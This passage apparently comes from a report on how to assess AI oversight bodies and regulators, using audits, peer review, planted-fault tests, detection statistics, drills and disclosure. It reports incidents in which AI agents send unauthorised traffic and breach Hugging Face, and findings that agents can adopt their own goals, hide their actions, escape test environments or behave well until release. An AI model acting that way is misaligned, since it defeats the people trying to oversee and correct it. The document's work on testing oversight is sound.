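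Mills reports that two senators introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a new regulator, a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The bill would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

### How New York City enforced its AI hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year, publish the audits, and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective".

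The audit included a second check of the regulator's work, which most assessments of regulators lack. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department had reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits. It had found the companies in publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The Comptroller's auditors then reviewed the same 32 companies.

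| | Department | Comptroller's auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Companies reviewed | 32 | The same 32 |
| Problems found | 1 | At least 17 potential violations |

The auditors reported on the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly made public.

If all 17 potential violations the auditors found were real, and the one the department found was among them, the department detected 1 in 17, or about 6%. Some of the 17 may not have been real, but the department's detection rate would reach 50% only if the auditors were wrong about 15 of them.

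Lack of expertise was only part of the reason. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had a formal workbook for such reviews but did not use it. It also could have consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which has technical staff, but did not.

The department also relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and few complaints reached it. The auditors called the city's helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post, reports 12 test calls, and two real complaints in two years. Twelve calls is a small sample, but with nine failures, the true failure rate is unlikely to be acceptable.

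The department replied that it had limited resources, which may well be fair, and that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. The latter point is weak because a regulator that receives two complaints and finds one problem in 32 reviews has little chance of seeing such evidence.

The 32 companies were probably not typical either. *Null Compliance* (2024) examined 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted a bias audit. The law lets employers decide whether it covers their tools, so the other 373 were not necessarily breaking it. But the department chose its sample from the few employers that had published something, so it could learn nothing about those that should have published and did not.

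The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to consult the technology office, check bias audits more thoroughly and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It refused to look into why it gets so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations, so the number of real violations may never be known.

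### What audit offices can do

A public audit office is well placed to assess a regulator. It usually has a legal right to see the regulator's files, it does not answer to the regulator or the regulated companies, and it reports publicly to a legislature that can act on its findings. Most audit offices can already recheck a sample of closed cases or make test calls, as New York's did, without knowing how a neural network works.

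Some national audit offices can do technical work. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that six did not meet basic requirements, such as those on bias or security. The audit covered the government's own use of AI, but auditors would need many of the same skills to judge whether a regulator had tested a system properly.

The main weakness of these audits is their timing. The New York audit appeared more than two years after enforcement began. The UK's National Audit Office set a better example. In July 2023, several months before the Online Safety Act became law, it examined whether Ofcom was ready to enforce it. An audit that early cannot judge performance, but it gives the government time to hire people and fix gaps before the regulator misses violations. The European Union could audit the readiness of its national authorities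 before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

Audit offices also can't force anyone to act. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a newer audit in which New York State's Comptroller criticised New York City for relying on its agencies to report their own AI tools. The city thanked the Comptroller and said it was reviewing the recommendations.

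### Peer review in nuclear safety

Auditors can tell whether a regulator followed its own procedures, but another regulator may be a better judge of whether those procedures are any good. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has organised such reviews for nuclear regulators since 2006:

1. A government asks for a review.
2. Its regulator compares itself with the IAEA's safety standards, plans how to close any gaps, and sends the evidence to the reviewers.
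3. A team of senior regulators from other countries, often between 10 and 20 of them, visits for about two weeks. They interview staff and accompany inspectors to nuclear sites.
4. The team makes recommendations where the regulator falls short of a standard, suggests other improvements, and notes good practices for other countries to copy.
5. The government normally lets the IAEA publish the report, and a second team returns a few years later to see what has changed.

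EU law requires member states to invite an international review of this kind at least once every ten years.

Watching inspectors at work is the most valuable part of a review, because it tests what they notice. But the reviewers are guests of the government and can be too polite. In 2007 a review team visited Japan, whose nuclear regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team judged the regulator to be effectively independent and suggested that the law could make this clearer. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded that the industry had captured its regulators.

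### Peer review in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, runs a stricter programme that is closer to an audit. It covers every member state, whether or not the state asks:

1. The state answers hundreds of standard questions about how it oversees aviation, and supplies evidence.
2. ICAO's auditors, some of them on loan from other countries' regulators, visit and check the answers against records such as inspectors' training files.
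3. ICAO calculates a score, which is the number of satisfactory answers divided by the number of questions that apply.
4. The state submits a plan to correct the failures, and ICAO monitors its progress.
5. ICAO publishes the scores, and warns other states about any serious safety concern that the state does not resolve quickly.

The questions cover eight areas, including whether the regulator has enough qualified technical staff. ICAO publishes a score for each area, so readers can see when a country has too few inspectors, even if excellent laws raise its average.

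A poor result can also cost a country's airlines business, because they cannot add flights to the United States if their regulator fails an assessment by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Few other methods have made a government fix its regulator's lack of expertise as quickly as this one did in India. India failed in January 2014, largely because its regulator had too few full-time flight inspectors. The government created 75 posts for them, and the FAA restored India's rating in April 2015.

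### Whether peer review would work for AI

Peer review would suit the EU's national authorities quite well. They all enforce the AI Act, Article 70 gives them a common list of required expertise, and 27 member states provide enough peers. It would not require a new law, because the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which also covers AI systems under the Act, already provides for peer reviews between authorities that volunteer. A review team could recheck ten closed cases, or give the authority's staff a flawed bias audit and see which flaws they find.

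The authorities that most need a review are the least likely to volunteer for one, and some states still have no authority at all. Early on, reviewers may also know little more than the people they review, so the scientific panel could lend each review team an expert.

Oversight of frontier models is harder to review. Very few public bodies can test these models, and those bodies have different powers, so a review could not judge them all against one legal standard. Nuclear reviewers can use safety standards agreed over decades, whereas experts still disagree about how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Governments that see AI as a strategic race may also refuse to show foreigners how they test models.

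A narrower version could still work. The British institute and the AI Office could independently test the same released model, then compare what each found and missed. Neither would have to reveal secrets about unreleased models. Because METR helps both bodies, at least one reviewer should come from a different background.

### Whether a regulator can buy expertise instead

Some people would object that a regulator does not need its own AI experts, because the best ones will not work for a government salary and a small country might need a specialist in biological risk only twice a year. The AI Office itself invited bids in 2025 for contracts worth about €9 million to help it test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Buying outside help is clearly sensible for specialised tests, and often the only option.

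National authorities in the EU cannot rely on contractors alone, because Article 70 of the AI Act requires them to have staff who are "permanently available". Contractors can also have conflicts of interest, because a firm that tests models for a regulator may later want a contract from the developer.

New York City's experience is the best evidence against relying on outside expertise, because a regulator needs enough knowledge of its own to recognise when a question is beyond it. The department could have asked the city's technology office for help without paying for it, but its reviewers did not ask, apparently because they did not realise that they were missing anything.

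A regulator also has to be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 Max. After two of the planes crashed, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found that the FAA had not understood the new flight-control software well enough to assess independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. This is an extreme case, because Boeing's staff were not neutral contractors, but a regulator that cannot understand a contractor's test report has much the same problem.

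A reasonable minimum is for the regulator to employ people who can write the contractor's instructions, repeat a sample of its tests and reject poor results. For a small authority, that might mean two or three people, with everything else bought in or borrowed from the scientific panel. An assessor can check whether the staff can do this by asking to see the most recent contractor's report they rejected and their reasons for rejecting it.

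## Testing whether overseers catch problems

The most direct way to learn whether overseers catch problems is to give them known problems and count how many they find. Their job titles don't show how well they would do. In New York, for example, state auditors found many potential violations of the city's AI hiring law that the city's own reviewers had missed.

### Why credentials are not enough

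In 2019 Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues combined 81 studies of whether people's earlier work experience predicts how well they do in a new job. The correlation was only 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. A 2022 review led by Paul Sackett estimated a higher correlation, about 0.33, for tests in which candidates do a sample of the work, but that still leaves most of the differences in job performance unexplained.

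An easy test can be as misleading about competence as a list of credentials. Firearms examiners compare the marks on bullets to judge whether the same gun fired them, and courts long accepted their opinions based on their training and experience. Scurich and Albright (2026) write in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* that experts now widely accept that credentials alone do not predict performance well enough. Examiners also take proficiency tests, in which a company sends the same samples to many laboratories. Examiners' error rates on these tests are usually 1% or less, but the president of the main testing company has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier.

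In 2023 the company sent out a harder test. None of the four bullets in question came from the suspect gun, and one was so different that almost everyone ruled it out. On the other three, examiners wrongly declared a match 19% of the time.

### When a checklist and an experiment disagree

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether the people who oversee a high-risk AI system meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. With a checklist, an auditor confirms that the overseer has been trained on the risk of over-trusting AI and that the system has a stop button. In an experiment, researchers record whether the overseer notices and overrides wrong outputs while monitoring the system for a set period.

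An overseer can attend training, know about the risk of over-trusting AI, and still accept a wrong output when busy. An overseer can also do well in an hour-long experiment but badly over a full working day.

Experiments are expensive, require expertise in psychology, and may need to be repeated whenever the system or the staff change. For some requirements, such as fairness, people disagree about which outputs count as errors. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when the checklist gives an unclear result. That is sensible for low-risk systems. For severe risks, a perfect checklist result does not justify skipping the experiment, because an overseer could get one by attending every course and still fail to notice any problems.

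### Planting faults

In a planted-fault test, someone outside the team puts a known problem into material the team is about to review. An internal auditor might get an access log showing that someone approved their own request to copy a model's weights. A board committee might get a safety report whose summary mentions 300 trials but whose appendix lists 30. The tester keeps a dated list of the faults and reveals them before anyone acts on the file. Members should know that some papers this year will contain planted faults, but not which ones.

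The Houston Forensic Science Center has shown that blind testing can work on a large scale. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how quality staff, who are separate from the analysts, make up cases. They copy the police's packaging, invent suspects using a fake-name website, and have the request appear under a real officer's name. Between 2015 and 2018 they submitted 973 samples. The laboratory completed 901, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

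Secrecy matters because people work differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories had more misses and more false alarms on samples that looked like routine work. According to *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process*, some laboratories reportedly stop their other work when a declared test arrives. They may also analyse the sample several times and report the average, instead of analysing it once as they would a normal sample. An AI evaluator that knew which assignment was the test could give it to its best person.

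#### Planted faults can be too easy

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) had twelve AI models review chip designs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs, but only 9 of 504 artificial bugs in the same designs. This is likely because an artificial bug often changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that looks right. The same difference could affect human reviewers. Artificial faults can also look out of place. Human raters in *Beyond Imitation* (2026) examined 50 contradictions that an AI had planted in research papers and judged that 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences.

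Missing information is especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to a range of AI reviewers. All of them missed the same seven errors, each of which Litvak had created by deleting something. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, describes the same difficulty among clinicians who check machine-written notes. A test for a safety committee should therefore include omissions, such as a report that leaves out an entire risk.

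The best faults to plant are probably real ones from past incidents, with the details changed. The tester should include both obvious and subtle faults and report the results for each separately, since a tester could get a high score by planting only obvious ones.

### How many faults a test needs

A reviewer who finds 15 of 20 planted faults has a detection rate of 75%, but luck may have raised or lowered that result. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 51% to 91%, so the reviewer might be excellent or might miss nearly half of such faults. Finding 60 of 80 faults gives the same rate with a narrower interval of about 64% to 84%.

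Suppose a board wants to show with 95% confidence that a reviewer's detection rate is at least 90%. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of finding all of *n* faults would be 0.9ⁿ. That is 5.2% for 28 faults and 4.7% for 29, so the reviewer has to find 29 out of 29. Each miss makes the test longer:

| Faults missed | Faults needed to show a rate of at least 90% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
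| 2 | 61 |

This test is strict enough that a reviewer whose true detection rate is 95% would find all 29 faults only about 23% of the time, so a board should not dismiss someone for missing one. The calculation also assumes that the faults are separate problems. Finding the same fault in 29 files shows little more than finding it once.

Few AI oversight bodies review enough files for testers to plant 29 faults in them quickly. Testers could spread the faults over a year, or give reviewers old cases and tell them it is a test, though the score will then probably be too high.

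### Counting false alarms

A reviewer who flags every file has a detection rate of 100% and is useless. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that a test of people who work with AI must measure both whether they catch its errors and whether they leave correct output alone. The tester therefore needs sound files as well as faulty ones. Suppose two reviewers each get 100 files, 20 of which contain a planted fault:

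| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 15 of 20 (75%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Sound files wrongly flagged | 4 of 80 (5%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Share of alarms that are real, in the test | 79% | 36% |
| The same in ordinary work, if 2% of files are faulty | 23% | 4% |

B finds more faults, but mainly by being quicker to raise an alarm. Psychologists separate the ability to tell good from bad from the readiness to raise an alarm with a measure called *d′*:

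*d′* = *z*(detection rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A scores 2.3 and B scores 1.5, so A is better at telling faulty files from sound ones. B might still be the right choice for screening out catastrophic faults, if a second person has time to check all the alarms.

Outside a test, somebody has to check by hand whether each alarm is real. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI tool that looks for mistakes in research papers found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. In a separate set of 60 papers, it raised 316 alarms, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%).

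Testers also have to decide in advance how to score "I can't tell". In the 2023 firearms test, almost half the answers on the three harder bullets were "inconclusive". Counting only the definite answers raises the error rate from 19% to 37%. Under this rule, an AI auditor who writes "insufficient evidence" in every difficult case would never make an error, despite being of little help.

### What covert airport tests show

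Airport security has one of the longest records of planted-fault tests. In 2015 undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got weapons and explosives past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts (Fortune, 2015). The detection rate was therefore 4%, with an interval of about 1% to 12%. In 2017 testers still succeeded roughly 80% of the time, and Fortune (2017) reported that the screeners, their equipment or their procedures were at fault.

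Those causes need different remedies. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes a newer covert audit in which investigators questioned whether the technology for detecting threats hidden in footwear was good enough to let passengers keep their shoes on. Retraining screeners would not help if the scanner cannot detect threats inside a shoe. After each miss, a tester should therefore check whether the evidence reached the overseer.

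The airports also show why overseers should not test themselves. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office, compared tests run by local airport staff with the same tests run by a team from headquarters, covering about 15,600 tests in 2017 and early 2018. At passenger checkpoints, the local testers consistently recorded higher detection rates than the headquarters team, and the gap exceeded the security agency's own limit for reliable results. One screener said that colleagues often recognised a test because local officials used the same bag every time. At another airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint.

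A more careful team at the agency told the airport's security director about the tests only just before they began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round because news of the tests would spread among staff. An AI company could do something similar by having an outside assessor send faulty files to several reviewers on the same day.

GAO also found gaps in what the local tests covered. The agency's risk assessment described 20 ways to attack through the faster lanes for pre-approved passengers, but only one of its 30 test scenarios used those lanes. Similarly, an AI developer that plants faults only in access logs, because those faults are easy to make, would learn nothing about how its reviewers handle biological risk.

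### Rehearsing incidents

Planted faults mostly test whether overseers notice a problem. A rehearsal tests two further conditions that *Keeping an Eye on AI* sets for a successful response: the overseers must be able to act, and the action must be available and workable at the time.

Suppose an exercise leader phones a developer's duty engineer at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and says that an AI agent in a test environment has contacted an unknown server. The leader answers questions as they come up but volunteers nothing. Observers record:

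- how long it takes to reach someone with authority to shut the agent down;
- what that person asks for before deciding;
- whether the shutdown works, on a copy of the system;
- when the board committee and the regulator hear about it, and whether what they hear is accurate.

A discussion around a table is cheaper than a live drill, but participants can say they would call a colleague without finding out, as they would in a drill, that the colleague's phone is off.

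Rehearsals can make overseers look better than they are. When a drill begins with a phone call, participants already know that something is wrong, which may be the hardest thing to discover in a real incident. Stopping an imaginary release also costs nothing, so a committee that readily stops one in a drill may give way when a real delay would cost a billion dollars. Designers can reduce the first problem by starting the drill with an ambiguous log entry instead. The second is harder to fix, though having a senior executive argue for the release during the drill would help.

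Nuclear power plants rehearse for rare disasters. American law requires mock attacks on each plant at least once every three years, but the guards know the date in advance, so the exercises show how they perform when prepared. AI oversight bodies have handled too few serious incidents for anyone to say how well their rehearsals predict their performance in real incidents.

### Giving several assessors the same system

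If two assessors examine a system separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many faults both missed, without planting any. Suppose the first finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 10 are the same. The first found 10 of the second's 15, a detection rate of about 67%. If that rate holds for all the faults, there are about 30 in total (20 × 15 ÷ 10). Together they found 25, so both missed about five.

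Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. It assumes that the assessors work independently and that all faults are about equally easy to find. Two assessors who trained together may miss the same faults. If 14 of their findings overlap, the estimate falls to about 21 faults, and they seem to have found all of them even if others remain.

Assessors with different strengths can find many more errors together than any of them finds alone. In Litvak's test, the best AI reviewer caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30, but together the reviewers caught 93. The assessors must not see each other's conclusions until they have finished. Scurich and Albright criticise the common forensic practice of telling a second examiner the first one's answer, which tends to reinforce errors and make them look confirmed.

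#### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have published three joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the July exercise, which involved institutes and offices from eight countries and the European Commission. One half of the exercise tested whether two AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore's institute ran the tests, and experts from the participating institutes judged the results.

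Even with shared guidelines, the human judges sometimes disagreed, for example about whether sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name is harmful. Two AI models also judged the results. They disagreed with the humans in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language, and were usually more lenient.

In the other half, the British institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran hacking tests on two models, with ten attempts at each task. In one set of 79 tasks, the first model solved 39 on some attempts but not others, and the second did the same on 45. Two equally good assessors who each tried such a task once could easily get opposite results. A regulator should therefore ask both to repeat the test before concluding that either is incompetent.

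The institutes ran the exercise to improve their methods, not to grade each other, so it is weak evidence of how competent each one is. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examined who did what in all three exercises. The lead institutes always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of them. They may have been able to, but the exercises did not test this. The organisers could test it by giving every institute the same model and question and letting each choose its own method.

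### Looking back once the outcome is known

In a look-back review, assessors sample past decisions and compare the overseers' conclusions with what later happened. The decisions are real, so nobody has to invent a fault. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is an obvious case to include. An assessor could check who approved the test environment and what they had read beforehand.

Knowing how a decision turned out distorts people's judgement of it. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. Some read that the harm was temporary and others that it was permanent, with all other facts the same. Changing the harm from temporary to permanent cut the share who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points. At least some reviewers should therefore see only the papers the overseers had at the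 time, and give their verdict before learning what happened.

Reviews of past decisions also don't show what would have happened if the committee had decided differently. If a committee blocks a model, nobody learns whether the release would have been harmless, so a committee that is far too cautious may never see evidence that it is.

Written forecasts make a review of past decisions fairer. Before each release, every member could privately record the chance that the model will cause a serious incident within six months. An assessor can then calculate each member's Brier score, which is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the incident happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If one of ten releases causes a serious incident, a member who forecast 10% for each release scores 0.09, while a member who forecast 50% for each scores 0.25. Ten forecasts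 are too few to rank members reliably, but having them on record stops members from claiming afterwards that they had predicted what happened when they had not.

### Overseers who depend on AI tools

Reviewers increasingly use AI to read logs, grade answers and summarise reports, which can make them worse at spotting the AI's mistakes. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%.

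*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where the AI was unsure of its answer. One form of AI help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had got right, but made no significant difference on questions the AI had got wrong. People who saw the AI's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct mistakes if this took extra work or if they thought well of AI. Reviewers may also check less if they believe errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the reviewers were AI models. When researchers told them that a drafter made errors 3% of the time, but the true rate was 30%, they checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the drafts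 reached the client with a wrong figure. Reviewers who knew the true rate let no wrong figures through.

Human checking is still often worthwhile. *For the record* cites a finding that human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed medical notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

A team that relies on AI tools should take the same test three times with different files: with its tools working normally, with a tool that gives some wrong answers, and with no tools. The second round shows whether the team notices when a tool fails, and the third shows how much skill the team still has without them. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported that doctors at four Polish centres found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than AI use may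 have caused the fall. A low score in the third round matters less if someone outside the team has checked that the tools are reliable and always available.

### Rare catastrophes

None of these tests can directly measure how well overseers prevent a catastrophe that has never happened. Ten years without one is only limited evidence that the risk is low. If the chance were 26% a year, there would still be about a 5% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe.

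Testers can only measure how overseers perform on the smaller failures that might precede a catastrophe, such as a model that escapes a test environment without doing damage, or a safeguard that staff have switched off for convenience. Relying on these tests assumes that a catastrophe would give some familiar warning, but a model that deliberately behaved well until release might not give one.

People are also worse at finding things they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in simulated baggage images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A test in which one file in five is faulty will therefore overstate how well reviewers do in a job where only one in a thousand is faulty.

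Regularly planting faults in ordinary work may reduce this problem as well as measure it, because reviewers then find faults often enough to keep looking. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. An AI oversight body could plant a few serious faults every month, as long as someone removes them all before the body decides.

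## Publishing the assessment and acting on it

After an assessor tests an oversight body, the company has to decide what to disclose. Customers and regulators need enough detail to judge how far they can rely on the body's verdicts.

### A disclosure for an invented committee

Suppose an invented frontier developer, Tarnbrook, has the improved release committee described earlier, with a machine-learning professor, a former bank risk chief, a security engineer, a biosecurity specialist and a model evaluator. It could publish this:

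| Item | Tarnbrook's entry, 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The committee decides whether a model is safe to release. At least two members must be able to work unaided in each of six abilities, and all members must be able to follow a discussion of each |
| Coverage | Members who can work unaided: model evaluation 3, statistics 5, security 2, biological risk 2, assurance 2, challenging management 3 |
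| Known gaps | Three members cannot yet follow a discussion of biological risk, three of assurance and one of security. Training starts in January. Nobody can judge whether a test environment would contain an AI agent, so an outside specialist advises on this |
| Resources and access | Four staff and $3 million a year. Members get the full test results seven days before they vote, but cannot read employees' messages |
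| Test results | An outside assessor planted faults in 20 of 60 files over a year. The committee found 12 of 14 visible errors and 2 of 6 omissions, and wrongly flagged 3 of the 40 sound files |
| Decisions | Nine releases reviewed: five approved as proposed, three approved with conditions, one delayed. Managers met two of the three conditions on time. The committee has never halted a running system, except in an observed drill in May |
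| Conflicts of interest | Tarnbrook gives the professor's laboratory $400,000 a year. The professor does not vote on models the laboratory helped to test |
| Next review | By 3 May 2027, or within 30 days of a serious incident or a member leaving |

A hospital thinking of buying Tarnbrook's model can learn from this assessment that the committee found 70% of the planted faults overall, but only a third of the omissions. If one report in five left out something important, about 15% of the reports the committee cleared would still have such an omission. The test included only six omissions, too few for a precise figure, but the result gives the hospital good reason to ask who else checks for missing information.

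Reading the entries together also shows that the committee falls below its own requirement when the professor steps aside over the conflict of interest, since the professor is one of only two members who can judge security unaided.

Suppose Tarnbrook had published this instead: "Our safety committee unites a world-renowned computer scientist, a former risk chief of a global bank and three award-winning experts, with over 120 years of combined experience." All of this could be true, but Tarnbrook could have written almost the same about the original committee, which had no member who could judge biological risk.

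Institutions often introduce experts mainly by their jobs and prizes. The UN's *Panel Members* page does this for the two co-chairs of its scientific panel on AI, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa. Bengio won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and is the world's most cited computer scientist. Ressa won the Nobel Peace Prize for journalism. Bengio's citations are decent evidence that he understands machine learning, but a reader would still have to work out which of the panel's 40 members can judge a test for biological weapons.

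### The tests in "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, proposed strict tests for what organisations disclose about control. They would put three questions to everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
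- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

Each answer must contain four things:

1. A named person who owned the decision. A committee or job title does not count.
2. The date on which the arrangement took effect, or will.
3. A number that somebody else can measure.
4. A stop that someone has used, or tested in front of an independent observer, or else an honest statement that neither has happened.

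If any of these is missing, they would publish the response as a non-answer. Tarnbrook would fail because it does not name who answers for the committee's decisions or state when the committee gained its power to stop a release, though both are easy to add.

For the third item, Rosenbacke and colleagues would rather count the decisions that changed after someone challenged them than count stops. Frequent stops could mean that the overseers are vigilant or that the company keeps proposing bad releases. At Tarnbrook, at most four of the nine decisions changed.

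They also want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to finish a review whose scope was fixed beforehand. They cite OpenAI, whose engineers noticed some of its agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The two durations don't measure safety, since a long review can still be bad, but a growing gap between them would suggest that the reviewers cannot keep up.

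Most companies could answer these questions without revealing anything about a model's abilities. But the four items test authority much better than competence. A named director who once pressed the stop button in a drill could satisfy all of them without being able to read a test report, so a company should publish test results as well. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions. Nobody has yet set up the independent body proposed in the paper to judge the answers.

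OpenAI's safety committee would have trouble with the third item. Its decisions are not public, according to an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal.

### What to name, withhold and update

Security and privacy affect the form of a disclosure more than whether to make one.

A company should name its committee members and the lead assessor, and describe their staff using aggregate figures. It can share each member's scores only with the board, although in a group of five, readers will often guess whose score is low. Rosenbacke and colleagues would withhold the names of people who challenged a decision, so that junior staff can object without being punished for it later, but would publish the name of anyone who overrode a warning.

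The board and the regulator should get the full results and the public a redacted version, much as Brundage and colleagues propose for audits. But it is hard to stop the company from cutting whatever embarrasses it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would allow redactions only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Some signatories run organisations that evaluate AI, so they would benefit from these terms. "Intellectual property" is also broad enough to cover most of what a developer would like to hide. An outsider who has seen the full text should therefore confirm that the cuts do not change the conclusion.

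An oversight body that keeps a finding secret should still disclose that the finding exists. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a government classify the content of a decision record but never the record's existence. Tarnbrook, for example, could report that it is withholding one result about biological risk until June because the result describes a weakness it has not yet fixed.

A company needs a fixed date for updating its assessment and a list of events that trigger an earlier update. If it updated only after "significant" events, it could decide that nothing significant had happened. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest updates every six months, which suits a frontier developer, but a hospital whose software rarely changes could reasonably publish once a year. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Illinois will require developers with annual revenue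 above $500 million to publish at least summaries of independent compliance audits from January 2028.

The company can write most of the disclosure itself, because it knows its budget and meeting dates. Outsiders should confirm the test results, the overseers' access and the conflicts of interest, because the company has the most reason to present these favorably. The company should mark which entries outsiders checked.

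Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* describes how international bodies handle declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's form in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps the forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. For an AI oversight body, a searchable database suits directors and lead assessors, who have public roles anyway, and confidential review suits junior staff.

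### The UN panel's funding ties

A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to slant their conclusions, while incompetence leads them to bad conclusions by mistake. Evidence of a conflict includes payments, shares, job offers and reviews of one's own work, whereas evidence of incompetence includes missed faults, misread data and failure to ask for obvious evidence. People often treat a conflict of interest as proof of incompetence, as in a dispute about the United Nations.

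On 21 September 2026, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced its first brief, on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The announcement described the panel's 40 members as independent experts.

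Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the kind of companies it assesses. According to the article, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Tech Policy Press had separately noted that the panel gets its money from three rich governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth.

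In the panel's defence, Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the members serve in a personal capacity and were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies. The UN also assessed candidates' declarations of interest before nominating them and agreed on recusals where necessary.

The rules behind that process could be more detailed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that the document establishing the panel did not set out how the panel would define its rules of procedure, whereas at the IPCC all the member governments decide on the rules for conflicts of interest. Concerns about conflicts also extend beyond money. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according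 to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The funding ties do not show that the brief was wrong, and it is not obvious which way they would bias it. An alarming report could hurt a donor with money in AI companies, but it might benefit one who also funds AI safety research. Redwood Research, which investigated the same incident with METR, is in a similar position. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, whose future giving depends heavily on two AI companies' stock market listings.

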